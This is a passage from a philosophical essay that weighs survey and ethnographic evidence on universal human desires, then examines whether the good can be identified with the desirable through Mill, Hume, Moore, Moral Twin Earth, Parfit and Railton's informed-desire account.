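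People find it harder to agree with everything when a survey forces them to choose. Ko and colleagues had 3,214 adults rank ten goals by their importance in their current lives. Keeping a partner and caring for family came top most often, and finding a new partner came last by a wide margin. In *Chinese and UK participants' preferences for physical attractiveness and social status*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave people in both countries a "budget-allocation" task, in which they spent a limited budget on the qualities they wanted in a partner. Such tasks show people's priorities but not how strong their desires are, and priorities depend on circumstances. Ko's participants averaged 47 years old, and many already had a partner, so had little reason to rank finding one highly.

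What people want can also differ from what they say they want. *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2025) compared the stated preferences of 10,358 people in 43 countries with their "revealed" preferences, meaning the qualities that went with a favourable view of an actual partner. People tended to favour partners who matched their ideals, but attractiveness mattered more than they thought, especially among women. Women also overestimated how much earning potential mattered to them, while men underestimated it.

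Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of what people want. In Walter and colleagues' study, women's partners were on average 2.4 years older, and men's were 2.3 years younger. A woman with an older husband may have wanted an older man, or her parents may have chosen him, or he may have been the best of the men available.

Researchers use ethnographies, the descriptions anthropologists write after living among a people, to study societies that questionnaires rarely reach. Ethnographies cover foragers and herders as well as city dwellers, but they record customs better than motives. For example, a report of a wedding shows that the society has marriage, but not whether the bride wanted to marry.

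### Family, status and finding a mate

Ko and colleagues also gave the inventory to 7,296 people in 27 countries, from the United States to Uganda. In every country, participants rated caring for family and keeping a partner above finding a new one. Psychologists measure such a gap with *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, or spread, of individual scores. They often call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. In a *Corrigendum* (2021), Ko, Pick and colleagues fixed coding errors in the Spanish data and put the gap between caring for family and finding a mate at 1.62. Differences between the sexes were much smaller. Men scored higher on finding a mate (*d* = 0.24), and women scored higher on caring for family (*d* = 0.32). The participants were 24 on average, an age at which one might expect finding a mate to rank higher. Even single people, in a larger pool that included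 American samples, rated caring for family above finding a mate (*d* = 1.03).

Pick, Ko and colleagues (2022) enlarged the project to 15,915 people in *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves*. They surveyed 32 countries between 2016 and 2019 and 29 during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, with 19 countries in both waves. The earlier wave contains most of Ko's international data, so only the pandemic wave is a new test of the family result. The result held in every country (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022, *Family still matters*). The average for avoiding disease rose from 4.04 to 4.70 on the seven-point scale, a *d* of 0.53. No other motive changed by more than 0.25, and the average for caring for family did not change significantly.

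The surveys used convenience samples of students, online workers and others the local researchers could recruit, and in many countries the sample came from one community or university. The samples probably include few subsistence farmers or foragers. The surveys are evidence that caring for family matters a great deal to educated, mostly young people in 42 very different countries. The average rating for caring for family was above the midpoint of the scale in every country, with a low of 4.84 in Sweden during the pandemic.

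The low scores for finding a mate also need careful interpretation. In the earlier wave, the average was below the midpoint in every country except Japan, but many of the participants already had a mate, so it would be strange to conclude that people don't naturally want one. A desire can be universal in the sense that nearly everyone has it at some time, and still score low in a survey taken on a single day.

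### What people want in a partner

Walter and colleagues asked 14,399 people in 45 countries, in person, to describe an ideal long-term partner on five traits. Women wanted better financial prospects than men did, by 0.30 standard deviations, and men wanted more physical attractiveness than women did, by 0.27. If scores follow a bell curve, about 62 per cent of women want better financial prospects in a partner than the average man does. Both sexes wanted kindness, intelligence and health more than money or looks. The team could correctly predict a participant's sex from all five answers 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent by guessing.

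The gap between men and women in how much they value a partner's money ran in the same direction in all 45 countries, from 0.12 in Spain to 0.56 in China. The gap over a partner's looks was 0.50 in Brazil but slightly reversed in China. The word "universal", which Walter and colleagues use for both gaps, therefore fits the money gap better.

Psychologists disagree about why men and women want different things in a partner. Evolutionary psychologists argue that pregnancy and nursing commit women to a larger minimum investment in each child, so selection favoured women who cared about a partner's resources. Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood trace the differences to the roles that societies give men and women, and predict that they will shrink as the sexes become more equal. In Walter and colleagues' data, couples were closer in age in more equal countries, as Eagly and Wood would expect. But the sex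 difference in how much people valued a partner's financial prospects was smaller in more equal countries on only one of six measures of equality, and the difference in how much they valued looks was smaller on none. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Are Sex Differences in Preferences for Physical Attractiveness and Good Earning Capacity*, studied 3,073 people in 36 countries and also found little sign that these differences were smaller where the sexes were more equal.

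This counts against the role theory, though not decisively, because a national index of equality may be a poor guide to the lives of the people who took part. An evolutionary prediction also failed in the same study. Earlier researchers had reported that people value looks, health and intelligence more where infectious disease is common, but Walter and colleagues could not reproduce the pattern once they controlled for wealth, region, latitude and religion. Larger tests are now possible with *Cross-cultural data on romantic love and mate preferences* (Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2025), which covers 117,293 people from 175 countries.

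### Brown's universals

In *Human Universals* (1991), the American anthropologist Donald Brown used the ethnographic record to describe what he called the Universal People, a composite of the features anthropologists had found in every society they knew well. His list, which he later extended to several hundred items, includes gossip, jokes, marriage, mourning, music, hospitality, envy and a preference for one's own children and close kin.

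Brown distinguished absolute universals from weaker kinds. Making fire is a near universal, because a few peoples reportedly used fire without knowing how to make it. A conditional universal holds wherever a certain condition is met. For example, not every culture ranks one hand above the other, but those that do prefer the right. Brown also acknowledged that nobody can examine every society, past and present, so any claim of universality is an inference from a sample.

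Most items on Brown's list of human universals are practices or abilities, so the reader has to infer the desires behind them. People everywhere mourn, and a desire for lasting attachment would explain this, but so might fear of the dead. Brown also did not choose items for their moral appeal, and the list includes both rape and its prohibition. A defender of the ethics of desire can use the list to show that human societies have a great deal in common, but cannot tell directly from it what people want.

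### Differences between countries and between people

Based on the averages and standard deviations published by Pick and colleagues, with the 32 countries of the earlier wave weighted equally, differences between countries account for an estimated 6 per cent of the variance in caring for family, 4 per cent in finding a mate, 14 per cent in self-protection and 16 per cent in status. The rest is variation between people in the same country, apart from some measurement error. Two Kenyans chosen at random will usually differ more in how much they care about family than the average Kenyan differs from the average Canadian.

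These percentages are rough. The samples are similar in age and education, which probably hides some of the difference between countries, while national habits in answering questionnaires may exaggerate it. Even when differences between countries account for a small share of the variation, the countries at the extremes can be far apart. The average score for caring for family was 6.39 in Senegal and 5.21 in the United States, a gap of about one standard deviation.

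Some of the variation within countries is probably genetic. Researchers estimate this by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. Tinca Polderman and colleagues (2015) pooled fifty years of such studies in *Meta-analysis of the heritability of human traits* and found that genetic differences accounted for an average of 49 per cent of the variation in a trait. For personality, Tena Vukasović and Denis Bratko (2015) put the figure at 40 per cent in *Heritability of Personality*. Personality is distinct from motivation but somewhat correlated with it. According to Pick and colleagues, agreeable people score higher on the desire to belong to groups, and anxious people score higher on self-protection.

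Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait between people comes from genetic differences, not how far genes are responsible for the trait. Genes build human legs, but nearly all the variation in how many legs people have comes from accidents, so the heritability of leg number is close to zero. A desire that everyone had to the same degree would also have no heritability, even if it were biological in origin. If status-seeking is heritable, that is evidence that people are born with different appetites for status. That would fit Arnhart's claim that temperament affects how people rank their desires, and it would make a single ranking for everybody less plausible.

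### Universal desires and evolved desires

A desire can be universal without natural selection having favoured it. Brown himself allowed for several causes of universals, including the spread of useful inventions from one people to another and facts that everybody meets, such as the difference between day and night. People can also reach the same answer by thinking. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that hunters everywhere throw their spears with the pointed end first, which does not require a gene for doing so. Nearly everyone today wants money, which has existed for only a few thousand years. They want it for what it buys, and selection may have shaped those further desires, but the fact that nearly everyone wants money does not show that it did.

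The social motives surveys illustrate the difficulty. The inventory's designers started with motives they believed had evolved, so finding those motives among people in 42 countries cannot by itself confirm that belief. Ko and colleagues look to other evidence. Human children do not produce as much food as they eat until somewhere between 15 and 22, whereas chimpanzees do so from about five. Over such a long childhood, parents and other relatives who wanted to help would have raised more surviving children. This is a much better reason to think the desire to help children evolved than a high average on a questionnaire, although culture surely strengthens that desire too.

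An evolved trait need not be universal either. Most adults worldwide digest milk poorly, but where people kept cattle, natural selection spread genetic variants that let adults digest it. Selection can also maintain several types in a population if each does well when it is rare. It can produce different tendencies in the two sexes, or a single tendency that responds to conditions. The wish to avoid disease, for example, seems to have responded to the pandemic in 2020.

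John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in 1990 that complex psychological adaptations must be nearly universal. A mechanism that depends on many genes working together could not survive if people carried different versions of it, because sexual reproduction would break up the combination of genes in every generation. In their view, people differ mainly in how strongly these mechanisms operate and what triggers them. The argument gives some reason to expect people to share desires but feel them with different strengths, which is roughly what the surveys show. But it applies only to complex mechanisms, and nobody has identified the mechanism behind most of the desires on Arnhart's list.

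### Hull, Machery and human nature

Even a full catalogue of common and evolved desires might not amount to a human nature. In *On Human Nature* (1986), the philosopher of biology David Hull denied that there is such a thing, at least as philosophers had usually understood it. He argued that a species is a lineage, so an organism belongs to it by descent and need not share any particular trait with the other members. Members can vary in any respect, since natural selection works on variation. A trait might at some time be unique to human beings and shared by all of them, but that would be a temporary accident of history. Hull therefore thought it unwise to base human rights on such a trait.

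Edouard Machery accepted the argument against essences but thought that the idea of human nature could be kept. In *A Plea for Human Nature* (2008) he defined human nature as the set of properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. Walking on two legs is part of it, though some people cannot walk and are no less human. Skin colour is not, because no one colour is typical. The belief that water is wet is typical, but it is not part of human nature either, because people learn it from experience.

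Machery doesn't say exactly how common a property must be to count as typical, and it is unclear whether his definition covers a tendency that evolved in only one sex. In *Human Nature: The Very Idea* (2012), Tim Lewens argues that biology can support only a very permissive notion of human nature, which includes any reliable disposition of the species and gives no guidance in ethics.

Arnhart can accept Hull's conclusion, since he requires only that human nature endure and allows exceptions to every desire. Machery's definition describes what he needs fairly well, but it has a drawback for him because it is purely descriptive. A man who doesn't want friends is unusual by that definition, but nothing follows about whether he is defective or ought to want them.

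### What an ethics of desire can take from the evidence

An ethics based on human desires needs desires that nearly all societies share and that are definite enough to distinguish one way of living from another. The desires need not have evolved, since, as Gage pointed out, even a creationist could appeal to them.

There is good evidence that people share some of the desires on Arnhart's list. The inventory covers health, mating, parental care, family, friendship and social rank, and the mate-preference studies add some support for beauty. The inventory has no scales for property, war, political rule, religious understanding or intellectual understanding. For those, the case rests on ethnography and history, where motives are hardest to infer. The desires that the surveys support best are also among the least disputed.

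A bigger problem is how general the shared desires are. Roger Sweeny, a reader of Arnhart's blog, noted that everyone has an innate desire to eat but learns what, when and how to eat. Similarly, a son who moves his mother into his house and a son who pays for a good nursing home can both agree with the survey statement "Caring for family members is important to me." Such surveys could show that a society that prevented both kinds of care was frustrating something nearly everyone wants. To choose between the two sons, one would have to know what their mothers want, how much each son is giving up, and how to weigh the mothers' wishes against the sons' sacrifices.

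## Whether the good can be identified with the desirable

Even if researchers settled which desires human beings share, Arnhart would still have to show that satisfying those desires is good. He relies on Aquinas's principle that a thing is good insofar as it is desirable, but "desirable" is ambiguous. It can mean what people desire, or would desire under certain conditions, or it can mean what is worth desiring. Hardly anyone denies that the good is what is worth desiring, but researchers cannot discover what that is by asking people what they want. Surveys would show what people desire, and it is far from obvious that this is the good.

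### Mill's proof

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), set out to show that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, meaning for its own sake. He admitted that nobody can prove a claim about ultimate ends in the ordinary sense, but he thought there could be evidence for one. He argued that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. In the same way, "the sole evidence" that anything is desirable is that people do desire it. Since everyone desires their own happiness, he concluded, each person's happiness is a good to that person. In the same sentence, he took the separate step of concluding that the general happiness is a good to everybody taken together.

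Mill also had to show that people desire nothing except happiness, although they plainly want other things, such as virtue and money. He answered that someone who at first wants money for what it buys may come to want it for itself, and having it then becomes part of their happiness. He said that whether people ever want anything else is a question "of fact and experience", which we answer by observing ourselves and others. Like Arnhart, he based ethics on a finding about what human beings want, though he thought they want only happiness, not the twenty things Arnhart lists.

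G. E. Moore made the standard complaint in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). "Visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means what ought to be desired, just as "detestable" means what ought to be detested. If people desire a thing, it can be desired, but it may not deserve to be. Moore added that some desires are bad, and that Mill himself called some objects of desire nobler than others, which would be inconsistent if being desired were enough to make a thing good.

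This refutes Mill if he meant that "desirable" and "desired" are the same. In *Mill's “Proof” of the Principle of Utility*, Sayre-McCord (2001) denies that he did. On this reading, he offered desire as evidence of value, not as its definition. We get our concept of value from our capacity to desire, as we get our concept of colour from our capacity to see, but neither is a concept of the experience itself. When I call a tomato red, I am talking about the tomato, even though I know its colour only by looking and may get it wrong in bad light.

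Francesco Orsi, in *Mill’s Proof and the Guise of the Good*, sets out the argument that this reading gives Mill:

1. If we desire something, it appears desirable to us.
2. The way things appear is normally some evidence of how they are, although other evidence can outweigh it.
3. So our desiring something is some evidence that it is desirable.

Philosophers call the idea in step 1 the guise of the good. Orsi concedes that the reading has weak points. Mill's comparison was with "visible", not with "red", and it is odd to say that something we see appears visible. Orsi suggests that by "visible" Mill meant something like "really there to be seen", so in both cases we move from an appearance to a reality. The argument also doesn't justify the word "sole". If nobody minded people destroying trees for fun, there might still be some other evidence that it was bad.

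Step 1 is also open to counterexamples. Mill himself described people who look over a precipice and feel a strong impulse to jump, though nothing about falling appeals to them. Orsi replies that Mill did not count such impulses as real desires. Arnhart cannot easily give this reply, because he uses "desire" for every impulse or inclination.

The charitable reading defends Mill against Moore, but it does not support Arnhart's identification of the good with the desirable. A thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, not the fever itself. Likewise, if people's desire for friendship is evidence that friendship is good, its goodness is something other than their desire for it. If anthropologists found the same desire in every society, that should add to the evidence, but the whole species could still be mistaken.

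### Hume and the missing premise

The most famous passage on the subject comes at the end of *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of Hume's *Treatise*. Hume remarked that writers on morality reason for some time about what is and is not the case, then suddenly put an "ought" or "ought not" in every sentence. He thought "ought" expressed a new relation, and asked how anyone could deduce it from others "entirely different from it".

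The point of logic is easiest to see in a short argument:

- Human beings by nature desire friendship.
- Therefore, people ought to make friends.

This argument is invalid. A hermit who believes that friends distract the soul from God can accept the premise and reject the conclusion without contradicting himself. The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that people ought to do what satisfies their natural desires, but that premise contains an "ought", and we did not get it from studying what people want. Arnhart's missing premise is that the good is the satisfaction of natural desires, or something very close to that. Hume's remark gives us a reason to ask for a defence of this premise, but does not refute it.

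The rule that no "ought" follows from an "is" needs some care even as a point of logic. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior gave what look like counterexamples. An "either … or" sentence is true whenever one of its halves is, so from the premise that the English commonly drink tea, it follows that either they do or every New Zealander ought to be shot. If that sentence counts as moral, a moral conclusion has followed from a fact about tea. If it does not, we can combine it with the premise that the English do not commonly drink tea, and the moral conclusion that every New Zealander ought to be shot follows from two non-moral premises.

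In *How to prove Hume's Law*, Gillian Russell (2022) proved a version of the rule that avoids such cases. The philosopher Charles Pigden (2025) explains the method in a review of her book *Barriers to Entailment*. Logicians often treat "this ought to be so" as meaning that it is so in every ideal world. Changing which worlds count as ideal can change the truth value of a normative sentence but not of a descriptive one. Russell proved that descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion, except where the premises guarantee that the conclusion is true whatever the ideals are. Prior's first argument falls under the exception, because as long as the English drink tea, his "either … or" sentence is true whatever view we take of New Zealanders. In his second argument, the premises taken together are not descriptive.

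Pigden draws a conclusion that helps the naturalist. Russell's proof also covers other barriers, such as the one between premises about the past and conclusions about the future. Nobody concludes from that barrier that there are no facts about the future. Hume's rule is therefore no reason to think that moral claims are neither true nor false, or that moral facts are not natural. Just as a physicist needs a law as well as past observations to predict an eclipse, a naturalist needs a premise connecting desires with the good. But physicists can test their laws against the eclipses that occur, and it is harder to say what would test the naturalist's premise.

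### Arnhart's psychological reply

Arnhart thinks it is a mistake to demand that values be deduced from facts. He argues that there is no "merely factual desire" separate from a prescriptive one, because we believe that whatever we desire is truly desirable for us. If we discover that we were wrong, we already have a motive to change course. Human beings with normal emotions react to certain facts with approval or disapproval, and their moral judgements generalise these reactions across a society. He therefore calls the move from facts to values "not logical but psychological". He believes that if we keep asking why we ought to do something, the only final answer is that it will fulfil us or make us happy.

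Arnhart claims Hume as an ally, and traces the sharp separation of facts and values to Kant. The *Treatise* gives him some support. Just before the passage on "is" and "ought", Hume asks the reader to look for the vice in a wilful murder. You find motives, passions and thoughts, but no vice until you find a feeling of disapproval in yourself. Hume says that when you call the murder vicious, you mean only that you have such a feeling "from the constitution of your nature". That is close to Arnhart's position, though Hume then compares vice with colours and sounds, which he thought were perceptions in the mind.

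An anonymous reader of Arnhart's blog replied that a desire, whether one calls it factual or prescriptive, is still a fact about the person who has it. From such facts, the reader argued, we can infer how people would live if they were to be happy, but not how they morally should live. Schebel similarly complained that Arnhart had simply assumed the most general "ought", that people ought to pursue the desirable. Gordon likewise wrote in the Mises Review that desiring something does not mean we ought to desire it.

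Another reader, Les Brunswick, defended Arnhart. He thought that philosophers wrongly imagine people to be sociopaths who will do no good until someone gives them a watertight argument. He may well be right about motivation, since most parents feed their children without needing a premise about "ought". But the critics were asking whether the step from "is" to "ought" is justified, and a psychological account can explain bad inferences as well as good ones, such as people's quite predictable inference that a man is up to no good because he is a stranger.

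Arnhart can say that the suspicious man is mistaken about strangers and would think differently if he knew more of them, which will often be true. But this defence depends on what "truly desirable" means. If it means what the man would want once he knew the facts, it describes a psychological condition, and Arnhart needs to argue that wanting something in that condition makes it good. If it means what is worth wanting, Arnhart has assumed the value he was supposed to find in human nature.

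Arnhart's claim that we desire things because we judge them desirable, known as the guise of the good, raises a further difficulty. If "desirable" meant only "desired", then to desire a holiday would be to judge that one desires it, and the judgement would be about one's own desire, not about the holiday. Sayre-McCord sees a similar danger for Mill, who has to suppose that a person can desire something before having any concept of the desirable. The guise of the good fits much better with the view that desire is evidence of value than with the view that value consists in being desired. Arnhart has also written that morality needs both reason and desire, and that not even Hume thought desire alone could be its foundation.

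### Moore's open question

Moore argued against identifying the good with the desirable in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*. He claimed that nobody can define "good" in other terms, and took "that which we desire to desire" as a plausible attempt at a definition. He did not say whose definition it was, but Pigden, in *Desiring to Desire*, traces it to the young Bertrand Russell. In 1897 Russell read a paper called "Is Ethics a Branch of Empirical Psychology?" to the Apostles, a secret discussion society at Cambridge. He answered that it was, because if the good is what we desire to desire, psychologists can find out what is good by finding out what we desire to desire. Pigden thinks Moore probably devised his argument to deal with theories of this kind.

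Moore's test uses questions that answer themselves. Anyone who asks "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" has not understood the words. By contrast, "Tom wants to win back the money he lost at cards, but would it be good if he did?" is a sensible question, which Tom's wife may be asking. Applied to the claim that the good is the desired, and following Pigden's reconstruction, the argument runs:

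1. Any competent speaker can sensibly ask, of something people desire, whether it is good.
2. If two expressions have the same meaning, every competent speaker can see this on reflection.
3. So "good" does not mean "desired".
4. The meaning of a word such as "good" is the property it stands for, so words with different meanings stand for different properties.
5. So goodness is not the property of being desired.

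Moore thought that the same reasoning would work against any natural property, and concluded that goodness is simple, indefinable and not natural at all.

Moore also had an older argument, adapted from Henry Sidgwick. Suppose that "good" meant "more evolved". Someone who urged us to prefer one society to another because it was more evolved, and therefore better, would have told us only that the more evolved society is more evolved. That gives us no reason to prefer it, because a definition cannot also be a reason to act. Likewise, if Arnhart held that "good" means "satisfies natural desires", he could not offer the goodness of liberal society as a further reason to support it. He could reply that he needs no further reason, because the desires themselves will move people. Pigden accepts replies like this. He thinks the older argument fails against Russell, who proposed his definition to explain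 why people are moved by what they think good, not to recommend anything.

### Definitions that are not obvious

William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore had begged the question. Someone who sincerely believes that "good" means "desired" will think the question about Tom's winnings is closed, so Moore needed an argument that it is open. Pigden disagrees, since the argument is valid and its premises do not include its conclusion. At least for "desired", Frankena's charge is not very damaging. Almost everyone, including Arnhart, thinks that some desires are bad, so Moore is not alone in accepting premise 1.

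Premise 2 is much weaker. A child can sort circles from ovals for years without being able to say that every point on a circle is the same distance from the centre, and may need convincing when told. If every correct definition were obvious to everyone who used the word, philosophers could never discover anything by analysing concepts, as Moore spent much of his career doing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Finlay adds that the failure of Moore's examples proves little. Even if "good" has one correct definition, it has infinitely many incorrect ones, so we should expect many attempts to fail.

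These replies don't save the crude claim that "good" means "desired", which fails because people sometimes desire bad things, not because of a subtle point about meaning. But they do leave room for more complicated definitions. In 1989 the American philosopher David Lewis proposed that something is a value if, under ideal conditions, we would be disposed to desire to desire it. He joked that he was the person Moore had warned his audience against.

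Pigden thinks that a weaker form of Moore's argument still counts against Lewis. If some competent speakers can conceive of something that meets the definition but isn't good, that is evidence, though not proof, that the definition is wrong. Martin Luther would have thought it ridiculous to treat the desires of fallen human beings, or even their desires about their desires, as a guide to the good. The King of Brobdingnag, in *Gulliver's Travels*, concludes from what Gulliver tells him that the English are vermin. Both may be mistaken about humanity, but neither seems to be misusing the word "good".

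Lewis had already answered that such stories lack detail. He argued that we would have to describe something bad that people would value even under ideal conditions, and that whenever we try, the people turn out to be less than ideal. Pigden supplies the detail with a science fiction example in which human beings spread through the galaxy and ruin every planet they reach. The universe as a whole would conceivably be better without them, yet people at their very best would presumably not want their species to die out.

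The example is good evidence against defining "good" by what human beings would want. It is not evidence against the narrower claim that "good for human beings" means what they would want under suitable conditions, since extinction would plainly be bad for them. Defenders of the desire view can adopt this narrower definition, but it covers only one species' interests, and they would still need to explain what that species may do to others.

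### Goodness and water

Naturalists can reply more ambitiously by rejecting premise 4. In 1700, people who understood the word "water" could have wondered, if someone had suggested it, whether water was made of hydrogen and oxygen. The question was open even though the answer was yes. "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning but name the same stuff, as chemists discovered by experiment. Philosophers call this a synthetic identity. Pigden credits Bob Durrant with pointing out, in 1970, that Moore needed premise 4 and was not entitled to it. Without that premise, goodness may still be the satisfaction of natural desires, even if "good" differs in meaning from every phrase about desire.

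According to the Stanford entry, most metaethicists now think that Moore's argument has no force against naturalism in general unless someone can substantially improve it. Arnhart's theory therefore survives the argument if read as a claim about what goodness has turned out to be. This reading also best fits his appeals to biology, since biological findings are not evidence about what a word means.

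But a discovery needs evidence. Chemists had samples of water, found that they shared a composition, and could use it to explain why water boils, freezes and dissolves salt. For goodness, the samples would have to be things we already take to be good, such as friendship and the care of children, and the explanation would have to be that they are good because they satisfy natural desires. The naturalist Nicholas Sturgeon offers a model of moral explanation, in which Hitler's evil was a feature of his character that explains both what he did and why we condemn him.

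If a critic asks Sturgeon which natural property goodness is, he can answer that it is goodness, and that no other description of it need exist. Arnhart cannot say this, because his theory is meant to tell us which property it is. He therefore has to beat rival identifications, such as Fales's view that goodness is flourishing and Copp's view that it is conduciveness to social cooperation. All three theories agree in easy cases such as friendship, which satisfies desires, belongs to a flourishing life and helps people cooperate. We can choose between them only where they disagree, for example over a desire that it would be better not to have, and there we have to consult our moral judgements about the case. Chemistry involves no such step, because the liquid in a flask does not depend on anyone's view of what ought to be in it.

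### Moral Twin Earth

The American philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked the comparison with water in a series of papers in the early 1990s. They adapted Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, an imaginary planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. The inhabitants call this liquid "water". Putnam held that their word refers to XYZ, since that is what they have always used it for. If a visitor from Earth says "Water is H2O" and an inhabitant says "Water is not H2O", both are right, because they are talking about different liquids. Once they learn the chemistry, they will see that they don't disagree.

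Horgan and Timmons were replying to Richard Boyd (not the Thomist Craig Boyd), who had proposed that a moral word refers to whatever property regulates people's use of it, as H2O regulates our use of "water". On their Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" much as we do, to praise and blame and to decide what to do. But they feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less, so their use of "right" depends on whether an act keeps certain duties, while ours (let us suppose) depends on its consequences.

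Suppose an official could prevent a riot by lying to one man. A visitor from Earth says the lie would be right, and an inhabitant says it would not. On Boyd's theory both speak truly, because "right" refers to one property when the visitor uses it and to another when the inhabitant does. They have nothing to argue about, just like the two people who said "water". This is hard to believe, because they seem to disagree about whether the official should lie, and they would go on disagreeing after learning which property regulated each word. Horgan and Timmons concluded that moral words do not work like "water".

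In a version for the desire view, the twins evolved to care more about rank than we do, and less about friends. A human says it is good to give up a promotion for a friend, and a twin denies it. If "good" refers to the satisfaction of the natural desires of the speaker's species, both are right. Arnhart might readily accept this, since he approves of Kirk's remark that the norm for the wasp is not the norm for man. No one sees a disagreement when grass is good for a horse but not for a dog.

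That answer works as long as each speaker is talking about what suits their own kind. It does not work if a human and a twin share a lifeboat and the twin says the food ought to go to the person of highest rank. Telling them that each has used "ought" correctly would not help them decide who eats. Moral Twin Earth therefore does not refute the desire view as a theory of what is good for a given kind of creature, but it is a problem for the view as a theory of what "right" and "ought" mean when people with different desires argue with each other.

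Naturalists have questioned the thought experiment. Copp (2000) replied that translators can reasonably match two words that play similar roles even if the words refer to different properties, so our willingness to translate the twins' "right" as "right" is weaker evidence than it seems. Dowell (2016) argued that we have no special authority about the meanings of words in an imaginary language. These replies weaken the evidence from translation, but I can tell without any intuitions about a foreign word that two people in a boat want incompatible things done with the food.

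### Parfit's triviality objection

Derek Parfit objected to this identification in *On What Matters* (2011). He argued that if being good and satisfying natural desires were the same property, then "What satisfies natural desires is good" would be as trivial as "What satisfies natural desires satisfies natural desires", because it would attribute to things a property already used to describe them. But the first sentence is informative, since philosophers dispute it and someone who came to believe it might live differently. Parfit concluded that it must be about two properties.

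Copp answers that identifying a moral property with a natural one can be informative, just as "water is H2O" is. According to the Stanford entry, Parfit probably adds little to Moore, since both start from the thought that such identities would be substantive and infer that moral and natural facts must be of different kinds.

Parfit had anticipated the comparison, though, and answered it with the example of heat. Before there was a scientific theory of heat, the word meant something like "the property, whichever it is, that melts solids and makes things feel hot". That description left a gap, and physicists' discovery that molecular energy has these effects was informative because it filled that gap. Parfit thought the concept of rightness has no such gap.

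A defender of the desire view needs to supply such a description. "Whichever property makes a thing worth pursuing" would do, but worth is normative, and the defender would still have to explain it. Psychologists could study everything mentioned in "whichever property people respond to when they approve of things after calm reflection". With this description, the claim that the property is the satisfaction of natural desires would be informative, and might even be true. But the Moral Twin Earth argument applies to this sort of description, because creatures with other natures might respond to a different property on reflection. This reply doesn't help a plain definition of "good" as "desired", because that definition already specifies the property and leaves nothing to discover.

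### Whether a natural fact can be normative

Some philosophers think all these identities fail for a simpler reason. They hold that moral facts concern what matters and what we have reason to do, whereas natural facts concern how things are, and that no fact of one kind could be a fact of the other. Ludwig Wittgenstein said he could see "as it were in a flash of light" that no description would capture what he meant by absolute value. David Enoch says the two kinds of fact are just too different to be identical.

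One response is to give up the assumption that moral facts must provide reasons for everyone. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton proposed "reforming definitions," which keep most of a moral word's old use and drop the parts that correspond to nothing in the world. On such a definition, moral facts would give most people reasons most of the time. Richard Joyce objects that authority is essential to the idea of morality, so if nothing has that authority, there are no moral facts.

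This response suits the desire view better than it suits some other kinds of naturalism. If nearly everybody has the desires in question, nearly everybody will have a reason of the relevant kind. The Stanford entry suggests that reformers could call such facts "normative enough for all practical purposes". Whether Joyce would have to agree depends on what we say to the exceptional person who lacks the desire, and to the ordinary person who has a stronger opposing desire.

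The other response is that normativity is itself natural. Schroeder, who explains reasons by desires, treats the explanation as a synthetic identity, not a definition. He asks those who find normative and natural facts too different to name a single general truth about the normative that his theory gets wrong. He also explains why the facts seem so different to them. Normative words such as "ought", "good" and "reason" are conceptually connected to one another but not to words such as "desire", as we should expect if the link between reasons and desires is a discovery. Copp has taken a similar view. Enoch replies that we should also expect this lack of conceptual connections if the facts are of different kinds, and that his own explanation is better.

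The feeling that the good differs from the desirable does not seem enough to settle whether they are identical. Many people once wrongly felt that no arrangement of chemicals could be alive. But they changed their minds because biologists could show in detail how cells feed, grow and divide. Naturalists have no comparably detailed account of how a fact about desire comes to be a reason.

Desire is at least a better candidate than most natural properties. If someone tells me the boiling point of mercury, I can reasonably ask what it has to do with me, but it would be odd to ask this on hearing that the next train will take me where I want to go. A defender of the identification still has to show that such a fact gives me a reason as well as a motive. The child who fears Santa Claus, in an example from Flanagan and colleagues, has only the motive. The train example is also an easy one, because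 the desire is mine and I am not mistaken about it.

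## Telling mistaken desires from sound ones

People can be wrong about what they want in two ways. A woman who orders fish without knowing that it has gone off wants a good dinner but has picked the wrong means. A man who spends ten years becoming famous and then hates being famous was wrong about something he wanted for its own sake. Arnhart leaves both kinds of error to prudence, but prudent people still need to know what counts as an error. Philosophers who have looked for a standard tend to give one of two answers. Some hold that a desire is mistaken if the person would reject it with better information. Others hold that it is mistaken if satisfying it keeps the person from what a human being needs to live well, whether or not information would change the desire.

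### Lonnie and the glass of milk

The best-known account of informed desire comes from the philosopher Peter Railton, whose *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk because it is familiar. Lonnie is homesick but also dehydrated, a condition travellers often can't recognize from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Clear fluids would soon make him better and even help with the homesickness, but he doesn't want them.

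If the good were simply what people desire, milk would be good for Lonnie. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains why it is not enough to define a person's good instead as what they would desire if they knew all the relevant facts. For example, the fully informed self of a labourer with little schooling might have learned mathematics and found out how enjoyable it is to prove a difficult theorem. That self would like to spend the evening on a hard problem, but the labourer wouldn't necessarily gain anything from doing so.

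Railton avoids this result by asking the informed self a different question. He calls the actual person A and the improved version A+. A+ has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, has unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination, and never errs about the means to an end. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual condition, rather than what A+ wants for himself. The two can differ a good deal. For example, A+ doesn't want more information, since he already has all of it, but he may well want A to look for some.

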